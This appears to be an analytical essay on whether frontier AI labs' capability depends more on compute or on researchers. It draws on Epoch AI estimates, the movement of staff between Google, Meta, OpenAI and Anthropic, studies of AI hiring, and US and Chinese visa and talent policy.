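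Compute doesn't explain the order of the open-weight models either. Raschka found that the best American one in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres. But nobody outside the company knows how much of that capacity its model developers can use, and the best American labs keep their strongest models closed.

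### Can skill, copying and distillation close a tenfold gap?

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that better researchers probably can't make up for fewer chips. Having few chips does give labs an incentive to save compute, and they can take more risks because an unusual idea that fails wastes less compute in a small training run than in a large one. But experiments need compute too, and some inventions help large models more than small ones. The Transformer, scaling laws (which predict how a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

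Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute. If so, Google and OpenAI may have made them because they employed the right people. Epoch AI's argument is also about the final outcome rather than any single model, so a lab short of chips could still produce a major invention but soon lose its lead.

Copying competitors helps, but it takes time. If a lab learned exactly how a competitor's model worked on the day it came out, a three-month training run would still leave the lab at least three months behind. Economists who study how research spreads between companies seem to think this spread is important, but Epoch AI doubts they would expect it to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. One paper Epoch AI cites found that a 10% increase in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3%, although market value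 is a poor proxy for AI capability.

Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't fit this account of copying very well. Moonshot released the weights 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model K3.1 Pro matched. Epoch AI allows three months for a training run, so Moonshot must have made most of its pre-training decisions before Fable 5.1 came out. It could still have learned from earlier models or used a competitor's outputs in post-training, which is much shorter.

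Distillation is the strongest of the three arguments for labs with few chips. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold reduction in compute needs is possible. As a rough illustration, suppose distillation helps as much as tripling a lab's research compute would. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have the equivalent of three tenths. In the earlier example, it would need twice the labour at an elasticity of 2.58, and 3.3 times at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough unless distillation cut compute needs by more than a factor of five.

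Epoch AI's explanation for the steady lag is that the compute gap probably hasn't changed much, so the capability gap hasn't either. This doesn't require Chinese researchers to be unusually good. Epoch AI thinks American data centre construction could widen both gaps in the near term, and that China is unlikely to close much of the gap within two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The evidence since then is mixed. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, whereas Raschka's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro closer to the frontier than R1 was. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because only revenue can pay for continued investment.

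### American labs with more and less compute

American labs face no export controls at home and recruit from much the same pool of researchers, so comparing them with each other removes some of the differences between countries. Epoch AI estimates each lab's compute at the end of 2025 in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The scores for models from spring 2026 use the same scale as the earlier table.

| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 | 90% range | A leading model, spring 2026 | Score |
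|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

In the spring, the models ranked in the same order as the labs' compute. This is weaker evidence that compute matters than it appears, because the last three scores are too close to separate and the ranges for compute overlap.

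The order changed later in the year. In June, a Claude model became the first public model to reach 323 points on the index Raschka used, and in September one became the first to reach 337. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models with 368. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model within a year of being, in Epoch AI's words, "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in compute.

This seems to be the best case for talent among the American labs, but Anthropic's rapid compute purchases in 2026 weaken it. If OpenAI spreads the $50 billion it has committed for 2026 evenly, it spends $12.5 billion a quarter. You reports a third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic, which is about 80% of OpenAI's quarterly spending, up from 42% in 2025. Half of that bill went on expensive short-term capacity, so these figures exaggerate how far Anthropic has caught up in chips.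 Much of the new capacity also probably arrived after Anthropic had done most of the work on the model that took the lead in June, so the later growth in its compute doesn't explain the whole result.

It is also hard to say how much less compute Anthropic had than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 42% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 measured by spending, but about three quarters at the end of the year measured by the electrical capacity of its data centres. The second figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, since it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips.

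The gap in research compute was probably smaller than the gap in spending. OpenAI spent about half of its $16.3 billion on research and training and the rest on serving users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion on research and training, so by this measure it had about half as much compute for that work as OpenAI. In the earlier example, a lab could make up for a twofold gap with 1.6 times the labour at an elasticity of 2.58, or twice the labour at an elasticity of 1. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't show that talent could overcome a tenfold gap.

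OpenAI has argued that its compute advantage over Anthropic will matter in the end. Kim reported on that pitch in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and thought that underestimating demand would probably hurt Anthropic. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. Yet Anthropic still had the leading public model in December, so the underestimate has so far hurt its finances rather than its models.

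A lab whose models sell well can also buy more chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Customers who liked its models paid for much of its new compute. Someone comparing labs at the end of 2026 might attribute Anthropic's excellent models to its large supply of chips, even though revenue from the models had helped pay for that supply.

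xAI, now part of SpaceX, offers a contrast. It had about 615,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, probably the fewest of the five largest American labs, but Grok 4 had used far more training compute than its score would suggest. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and the price at up to $15 billion a year.

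Anthropic evidently valued these chips more than xAI did. The deal suggests that Anthropic was like Lab B, with more work than its chips could handle, while xAI was closer to Lab A, with chips its staff couldn't use as well. But xAI may have been short of customers rather than researchers, and a high enough price could have persuaded it to give up chips it needed. It also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so it still wanted more chips.

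### Researchers choose labs with more chips

Labs with fewer chips may also struggle to attract good researchers, because a researcher with a promising idea can test it sooner in a lab with plenty of chips and is more likely to see it used in a leading model. When Meta was recruiting for its new AI lab in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay and also promised that the lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute", which suggests that Meta thought money alone might not be enough.

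Labs with more compute also tend to pay more. Epoch AI puts the salaries of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, it finds that the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much. This is consistent with a given skill being worth more to a lab that has more compute to apply it to.

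When a lab with few chips succeeds, supporters of the compute view can call it an exception and argue that most of the best researchers will end up at the labs with the most chips. Supporters of the talent view can reply that, if so, comparisons between labs overstate the effect of compute, because they count the researchers' contribution as part of it.

The same problem affects Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If researchers become better at using compute, a lab will pay them more and also buy them more chips. Pay and compute per employee then rise together, which the formula counts as compute replacing people, even though each has made the other more valuable. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this by using local wages for skilled workers, which shouldn't depend on how one AI lab does its research. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for experiments. But local wages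 can't correct for the assumed ratio of research to training compute, so the two estimates still disagree.

The formula also assumes that a lab can add labour after it loses compute. In the example, the lab that lost nine tenths of its chips needed 2.5 times the labour even at the most favourable elasticity. It would have to hire those people just when its best researchers had more reason to leave for a lab that could run their experiments.

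## When researchers change companies, does capability go with them?

If a lab's capability depends on its people, the lab should get weaker when they leave, and their new employer should get stronger. Researchers now change companies often enough to test this. In August 2026, Zeki Data, the British company that recorded DeepMind's falling share of hiring, used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives or interns. Nolan notes that the method may miss some people in these jobs. The count may also omit some of the best-known departures because it excludes managers and executives.

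### Hires and departures

Zeki compares the number of people each lab hires with the number who leave.

| Lab | Period | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April–June 2023 | 12 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | July–September 2026 | 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | Not given |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

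DeepMind still hires more people than it loses, but by a much smaller margin than three years ago. The ratio is a poor guide to how well a lab keeps its staff, because it also depends on how fast the lab is growing:

hires per departure = 1 + growth rate / departure rate,

where both rates are shares of the staff at the start of the year. If every lab lost 10% of its researchers a year, Anthropic's average growth would give it 16 hires per departure, while DeepMind's would give it fewer than four. The formula also works backwards. If Anthropic and OpenAI grew at their average rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of its research staff that year and OpenAI about 21%.

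DeepMind looks better in an earlier dataset. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But almost 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way.

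Most people who leave DeepMind take their experience to a direct competitor. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki also reports a net loss of specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images and sound as well as text), who made up 19.2% of leavers but 15.6% of joiners. These percentages don't establish a net loss, because at two hires per departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and 200 joiners about 31.

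### Meta buys a team

Meta had plenty of chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the models disappointed. The high ranking Meta advertised on a public leaderboard came from a version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta then postponed the largest Llama 4 model. Business Insider found that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the original 2023 Llama paper had left Meta by May 2025, several of them for the French lab Mistral.

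Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to rebuild Meta's whole AI operation. *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (刘, 2026) reports that he took advice and concluded that a small team of exceptional people would do better than a large one. He picked some of Meta's strongest staff, recruited others with enormous pay offers, and gave each researcher a lot of compute. Alexandr Wang, who joined when Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, runs the new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

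Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI within about a month, and Axios reports that several other prized recruits also left quickly. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. Yann LeCun, who had founded its older research lab, left at the end of the year to start a company.

Meta's models improved anyway. By spring 2026, its first new model, Muse Spark, was within two points of Google's and Anthropic's leading models on Epoch AI's scale. In September, an updated version came third on the Intelligence Index, a score the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. 刘 reports that Wonder Full also came third, with 56 points to the leader's 58.

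Fried (2026) wondered in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* whether Meta's claimed advantages would hold up in independent testing. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) provided a harder test by replacing several parts of its index. About 60% of the new version uses private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for.

| Model | Developer | Old index | New index |
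|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 | 44 |

The two versions of the index use different scales, so only the gaps between models are comparable. Muse Wonder was one point behind GPT-6 Astra on the old index and 13 behind on the new one. Its score of 44, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), also puts it two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These scores are for the standard Muse Wonder. Wonder Full scored four points higher on the old index and might do better on the new one too.

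Meta may have tuned its models to familiar tests. 刘 quotes an engineer who suspected this after spending $200 trying Muse Wonder on a game and other software and finding it far worse than the two biggest labs' models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) addresses this complaint by comparing tasks the company focused on in post-training with tasks it did not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark would predict. This suggests real progress between Meta's own models, but not that they match Anthropic's or OpenAI's on unfamiliar work.

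Meta's experience supports the view that people matter, since chips alone hadn't been enough for Llama 4. After the hiring, a new team took 14 months to rebuild the company's training software from scratch and produce models close to the frontier, at least on some tests.

Meta bought hardware as well as people. It trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and credits their better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models. According to 刘, Meta executives put the cost of running a gigawatt cluster at about $15 billion a year. Even 50 recruits at a reported $250 million each over four years would cost only about $3.1 billion a year. Zuckerberg credits the combination of good people and plenty of compute for each of them. No one knows how the new team would have done with the hardware used to train Llama 4.

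### Google after the departures

Google lost several prominent researchers to competitors in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI. He had co-written the paper that introduced the Transformer and helped lead the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Within two days, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced he was leaving for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

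In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to found a start-up, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis announced the same day that he would hand day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu. The Week's *Google* (2026) called it an exodus of talent.

Google's models then did better than they had for months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon, released on September 30, tied with GPT-6 Astra on the old index. It scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model in the same class. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Neon scored a point higher than Carbon but came third because OpenAI and Anthropic had since released new models.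 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Google's Carbon, Argon and Neon also held the top three places on Arena on November 22, with Muse Wonder fourth. Arena ranks models by having people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, adds that Claude Fable 5.2 still led a separate ranking for agents, with Neon second and Argon eleventh.

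Argon came out less than four months after Shazeer left. If pre-training takes about three months, Google must have made most of its important choices about Argon while he was still there. Gemini 4 may therefore owe a good deal to people who now work for competitors, and it is too early to conclude that Google didn't need them. Models that Google designs without them will be a better test, but most of those probably won't appear until 2027.

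The departures didn't cause Google's earlier weakness. When Argon came out, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. That gap began in February, about four months before Shazeer left. Current and former staff told Nolan that frustration with Google's place in the AI race was one reason people were leaving. Anyone who simply matched departures with weak models would therefore mistake a partial cause of the departures for their effect.

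The same delay makes it hard to attribute a new employer's results to the researchers it hired. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in November, five months after Shazeer's move, but the company was already near the top and had thousands of other employees. He may yet improve its models a great deal. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes what such researchers offer beyond the contents of papers and code, including judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. Recruiting may show results first, as it did when Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper, while a better choice of research ideas could take a year or more to reach a product.

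Google also kept its training software, data and records of past experiments, along with most of the staff who knew how to use them. Some know-how was probably lost, but most of what a departing researcher knows also remains at the old lab. The new lab gains whatever the researcher remembers, along with the future work that the old lab loses.

A company can break up a team's know-how by reassigning its members, even if nobody leaves. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects over the preceding year, including Gemini and nuclear fusion. Those who stayed keep their individual skills but no longer work together as a group.

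### New labs founded by experienced people

Anthropic is the best example of capability moving with people. A group of OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and by December 2026 it had the highest-scoring public model. OpenAI was close behind, so their departure created a second frontier lab while OpenAI remained one too. But Anthropic took years and billions of dollars of compute to catch up, so the founders' know-how was useful only with much more investment.

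xAI caught up faster. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven others, many of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The next year, xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. In February 2025, less than two years after the company's founding, Grok 3 reached the top of the Arena leaderboard. A new institution can evidently reach the frontier quickly if it starts with experienced people and can afford an enormous number of chips.

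Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. The following month, Musk said it hadn't been built right the first time and was being rebuilt. xAI still produces competitive models. Grok 4.7 scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' test of office work, though no Grok model was among the top six on the new overall index in late October.

xAI's overall position has therefore slipped since Grok 3, but the departures are only one possible reason. Grok 4 had already gained less from its training compute than its size would suggest, before most of the founders left. Competitors were also buying more chips, and Musk's remark suggests that the organization had problems of its own. Some founders may have left because of those problems, as some researchers apparently did at Google.

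Thinking Machines Lab had prominent founders but much less compute. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced the company in February 2025 with a team of about 60, roughly 20 of them from OpenAI. Investors put in $2 billion that July. In October the company released its first product, Tinker, which lets customers adapt open models that other companies trained.

Four of its co-founders have since left:

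- Andrew Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025.
- Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Zoph left OpenAI again in June.
- Lilian Weng left in July 2026, saying she wanted a more focused position. The Information reported that she was also returning to OpenAI.

No Thinking Machines model was among the top six on Artificial Analysis' index in late October. Repeated departures probably made it harder for the team to build routines and shared experience. But at the rate Meta's executives gave, $2 billion would pay for a gigawatt cluster for only about seven weeks, so Thinking Machines might have struggled to compete at the frontier even if everyone had stayed. A lack of chips may be one reason some of its founders left.

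OpenAI regained at least two former employees, along with whatever they had learned at Thinking Machines. Returning researchers already know many of their colleagues and some of the lab's routines, so they may become useful sooner than other recruits. A large lab can keep working while some of its people try a start-up, then hire them back, but a start-up that loses four founders has few people who can replace them.

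### What ordinary companies gain from hiring AI workers

These cases involve a handful of labs, each with its own complications. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) looks for an average effect across thousands of ordinary companies. It uses 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and identifies about 1.2 million AI workers from keywords in job titles and descriptions. Of the 3,502 public companies in the sample, 2,189 had hired AI workers, who came from nearly 16,000 employers.

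For each company, Wang and colleagues measured how much AI work its recruits' former employers did. The measure, which they call the AI pool, is

AI pool = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> × *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of employer *i*'s staff who are AI workers and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from there. If half the recruits come from an employer where 2% of the staff do AI work and half from one where 0.4% do, the pool is 1.2%.

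Wang and colleagues then estimated how sales vary with this pool, controlling for a company's materials, capital and workforce. The elasticity was about 0.005, so a company with twice the AI pool of a similar one would have about 0.35% higher sales. Earlier studies of information technology (IT) workers found elasticities of 0.02 to 0.03, which imply 1.4 to 2.1% higher sales. The raw effect of hiring AI workers is several times smaller than the effect found for IT workers.

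It becomes larger only after an adjustment for the number of workers involved. AI workers made up about 0.2% of the workforce and IT workers about 2%. Dividing each percentage effect by its share of the workforce gives

0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for AI, and 2 / 2 = 1 to 3 / 2 = 1.5 for IT.

On this basis, the AI effect is 1.7 to 2.5 times the IT effect, slightly less than the "two to three times" in the paper's abstract.

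The gains also depended on where the recruits had worked. Companies benefited from hiring people whose former employers had flat hierarchies or did a lot of prototyping and controlled experiments. Once the analysis included either feature, the amount of AI work at the former employer no longer had a statistically significant effect. When Wang and colleagues included both, only flatness remained significant. They argue that people at such employers do more varied work and learn how to fit AI to a particular business. Consistent with this, recruits from these companies held more job titles and received larger pay rises.

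But the measure of flatness is questionable. It divides the number of employees by the number of levels in the hierarchy, of which the method recognizes at most twelve. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and two levels scores 25. A high score can therefore mean only that the employer is large. Some of the apparent benefit of flat organizations may come from hiring people with experience at big companies.

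Cause and effect are uncertain here too, because well-run companies may both sell more and attract recruits from better employers. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect hiring but shouldn't directly affect sales. They also used the hiring patterns of the companies that recruits came from. Both methods again gave positive effects, but the estimates were larger than before, and Wang and colleagues rely only on their direction.

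The study is weak evidence about the size of any effect at a frontier lab. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies, so the sample doesn't cover their sales. Most of the AI workers in the data were probably applying existing methods in ordinary businesses, and the records end a year after ChatGPT appeared. The study also measured sales, while a lab mainly wants a more capable model. When one frontier lab recruits from another, it can't gain much from the other's greater use of AI, since both labs specialize in AI.

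The finding about former employers is more relevant. If it is right, two equally talented researchers can bring different things to a new job because they learned different habits at their old labs. Someone who has worked on only one narrow part of training may be less useful to a new lab than someone who has followed a model from data to release. But the study tested this in ordinary companies, and a lab with thousands of researchers might have more use for the specialist.

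### How companies try to keep people and secrets

Some companies make departing staff wait before they can join a competitor. Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses of six to twelve months for some researchers, who received their normal salaries but had no work to do. Long notice periods have a similar effect when the employer keeps people away from the office. The secrets researchers know go out of date during the wait, but their skills decline much less, although a year without access to a large cluster might make some of their experience less relevant.

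Non-compete clauses work only where courts enforce them. English courts may enforce them if they are no broader than the employer reasonably needs, but California treats nearly all of them as void. DeepMind can therefore delay researchers in London more easily than Google can delay its staff in Mountain View. Even where the clauses are enforceable, they may have little effect on whether people leave. Wang and colleagues cite a study of executives in which those who had signed a non-compete were about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year.

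Employees who leave a company give up the shares they haven't yet received, which gives them a reason to stay no matter where they live. OpenAI reportedly offered staff bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in additional shares to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Such offers work less well against a rival that can replace the lost shares with its own. They also don't keep people from leaving if they have already received most of their shares, as many of Anthropic's early employees probably have.

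Offering shares can attract the wrong recruits. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about people joining for the money rather than the company's mission. Someone who joined mainly for the shares has less reason to stay after receiving them.

Google has also paid to bring people back. In 2024, it spent more than $2 billion on a deal with Character.ai that returned Shazeer and part of his team to the company, but he left again in less than two years. When Dean and his colleagues left, Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in their start-up. Alphabet will share in any financial success, but they no longer work on Gemini.

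SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that human resources and recruiting accounted for 9.2% of employees at six AI labs, a larger share than at the big technology companies. It lists competition for staff as one of several reasons that labs need such large support departments.

Trade-secret law lets a company sue over confidential information even in California. It works best for explicit knowledge, such as code, designs and customer lists, because a court can identify what someone took and order its return. It is much harder to show that a researcher's judgement about experiments belongs to a former employer. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to obtain secrets. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the departing employees had done but did not describe any misconduct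 by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to revise it.

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios. Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from people it was considering hiring. If that is true, OpenAI got some of the information before the candidates changed jobs, possibly from people it never hired, and a non-compete clause would not have prevented this.

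## Where do AI researchers work, and can governments keep or attract them?

A researcher who leaves Google for ByteDance rather than OpenAI may take years of experience from the United States to China. Both the American and Chinese governments now restrict who can cross their borders to work on AI. Whether these restrictions matter depends on how many leading researchers move.

### Counting leading researchers

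The best-known count of leading AI researchers is the Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker, first published in 2020. It includes people who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. For the 2019 conference, the tracker sampled 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and covered all 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. The method gives every author equal weight and misses people at secretive labs who no longer publish.

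The institute repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022. The results in the table are from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, except for a figure in the last row, which is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
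| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Share of authors at US institutions with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |

Chinese-educated researchers at US institutions made up about 16% of all authors in both 2019 and 2022 (the first row multiplied by the last, 0.59 × 0.27 and 0.42 × 0.38). NeurIPS accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022, so the number of these researchers probably grew. The apparent American decline is mostly due to an increase in authors working in China. In 2019, 56% of authors with Chinese first degrees were at US institutions. By 2022, only about a third were (16% out of nearly 50%).

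Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then followed the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at US institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. In a sample this small, the true share who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%, which is consistent with the long-run stay rate of around 90% for Chinese students who take American doctorates. US institutions therefore lost about 2.3% of the group a year, while OpenAI's hiring figures imply that it lost about 21% of its research staff in 2025 alone, so researchers seem to change companies far more often than countries.

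The study classifies institutions by headquarters location, so it may count someone in an American company's Beijing office as working for a US institution. It also covers people already established in 2019 and can't show what a student choosing a university today will do.

Averages also don't show how much a few people can matter. Of the ten who went to China, two founded start-ups, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, the lab behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other senior researchers have returned more recently. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent later that year.

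### Who built DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek competed with American labs despite having far fewer chips, which made people curious about its staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models.

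| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Not all of these people are researchers. The V3 paper's 197 authors include 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. Of the 49 people with US affiliations in the first study, 31 had spent only a year in the US, and nine had spent five years or more.

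Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave, and that China now produces frontier researchers who never needed American training. According to the Hoover Institution, they expect export controls on chips to slow China but not stop it, and warn that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed up the growth of training in China. In a broader report on American science and engineering, published in September 2026, they warned that the country's advantages over China were narrowing rapidly.

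The data from the study of DeepSeek's authors can't support the claim about people leaving. The study starts with people who worked for a Chinese company, so it was bound to find many returnees. If 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, 100 of them go home, and a Chinese lab hires 50 of those, then all 50 will have left the United States, even though 90% of the original group stayed. To measure retention, researchers have to start with people in the United States and follow them, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

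The OpenAlex database may also have confused people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers, which all seem unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek engineers. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported on OpenAlex's user forum that one record appeared to combine a metals researcher with a biomedical one. Two other users replied that they had found similar mistakes.

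College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* searched online profiles by hand and got different results from Zegart and Johnston for some of the same people. It found that Zhenda Xie had studied at two Chinese universities, while Zegart and Johnston report that Xie spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American scientific society. They also say that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved back and forth between China and the United States, but College Towns reports that he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University.

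The 2026 update reports that 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number that appeared on the first five, so they should be the same people. The first study found that 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, but the update puts the number at ten. A change in the database seems a more likely explanation than four members of DeepSeek's central team taking positions abroad within a year.

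Mistakes of this kind mostly add foreign experience that people never had. If OpenAlex wrongly attaches a foreign affiliation to a fraction *m* of the people who never left China, then

measured share = true share × (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 20%, a measured share of 54% would mean a true share of about 67%. The catalogue can also split one person's career between two records, which would hide time spent abroad, but the hand search suggests the first kind of error is more common here. College Towns found degrees for 12 of the 18 core contributors to DeepSeek-R1, and all 12 had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. Another DeepSeek paper had two authors with doctorates from Australia and Texas.

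So DeepSeek's staff are probably more home-grown and less American-trained than Zegart and Johnston's figures suggest. Stricter American visa rules would therefore do little to deprive a company like DeepSeek of staff.

### American fees and prosecutions

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for a few years. In September 2025, President Trump ordered the fee for new visas raised to $100,000, from between $2,000 and $5,000. Twenty states challenged the increase, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in July, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.

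Trump extended the order until September 21, 2027 anyway, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported on September 19 that the government still could not collect the fee. The appeals court was reviewing Sorokin's ruling, and another court was considering a separate challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group.

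Even if the government wins, the fee would barely affect what a frontier lab pays for a researcher. Anthropic spends nearly $1.3 million a year on the average employee. Spread over three years, the fee would add about $33,000 a year, or less than 3%. For a start-up paying someone $150,000 a year, it would add 22%. The fee could therefore help the richest labs by discouraging smaller competitors from hiring abroad.

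The order also exempts people who are already in the country on student visas. A lab would therefore not pay the fee to hire a foreign researcher who finishes an American doctorate, but would pay it to hire an engineer directly from Beijing or London. Direct hiring from abroad becomes more important as more Chinese researchers do their doctorates at home. Delays and stricter checks may matter more than the fee. Geo News reports that changes in screening and processing have affected companies' hiring and expansion plans, and that some of the largest users of the visa, including Alphabet, are expanding in India.

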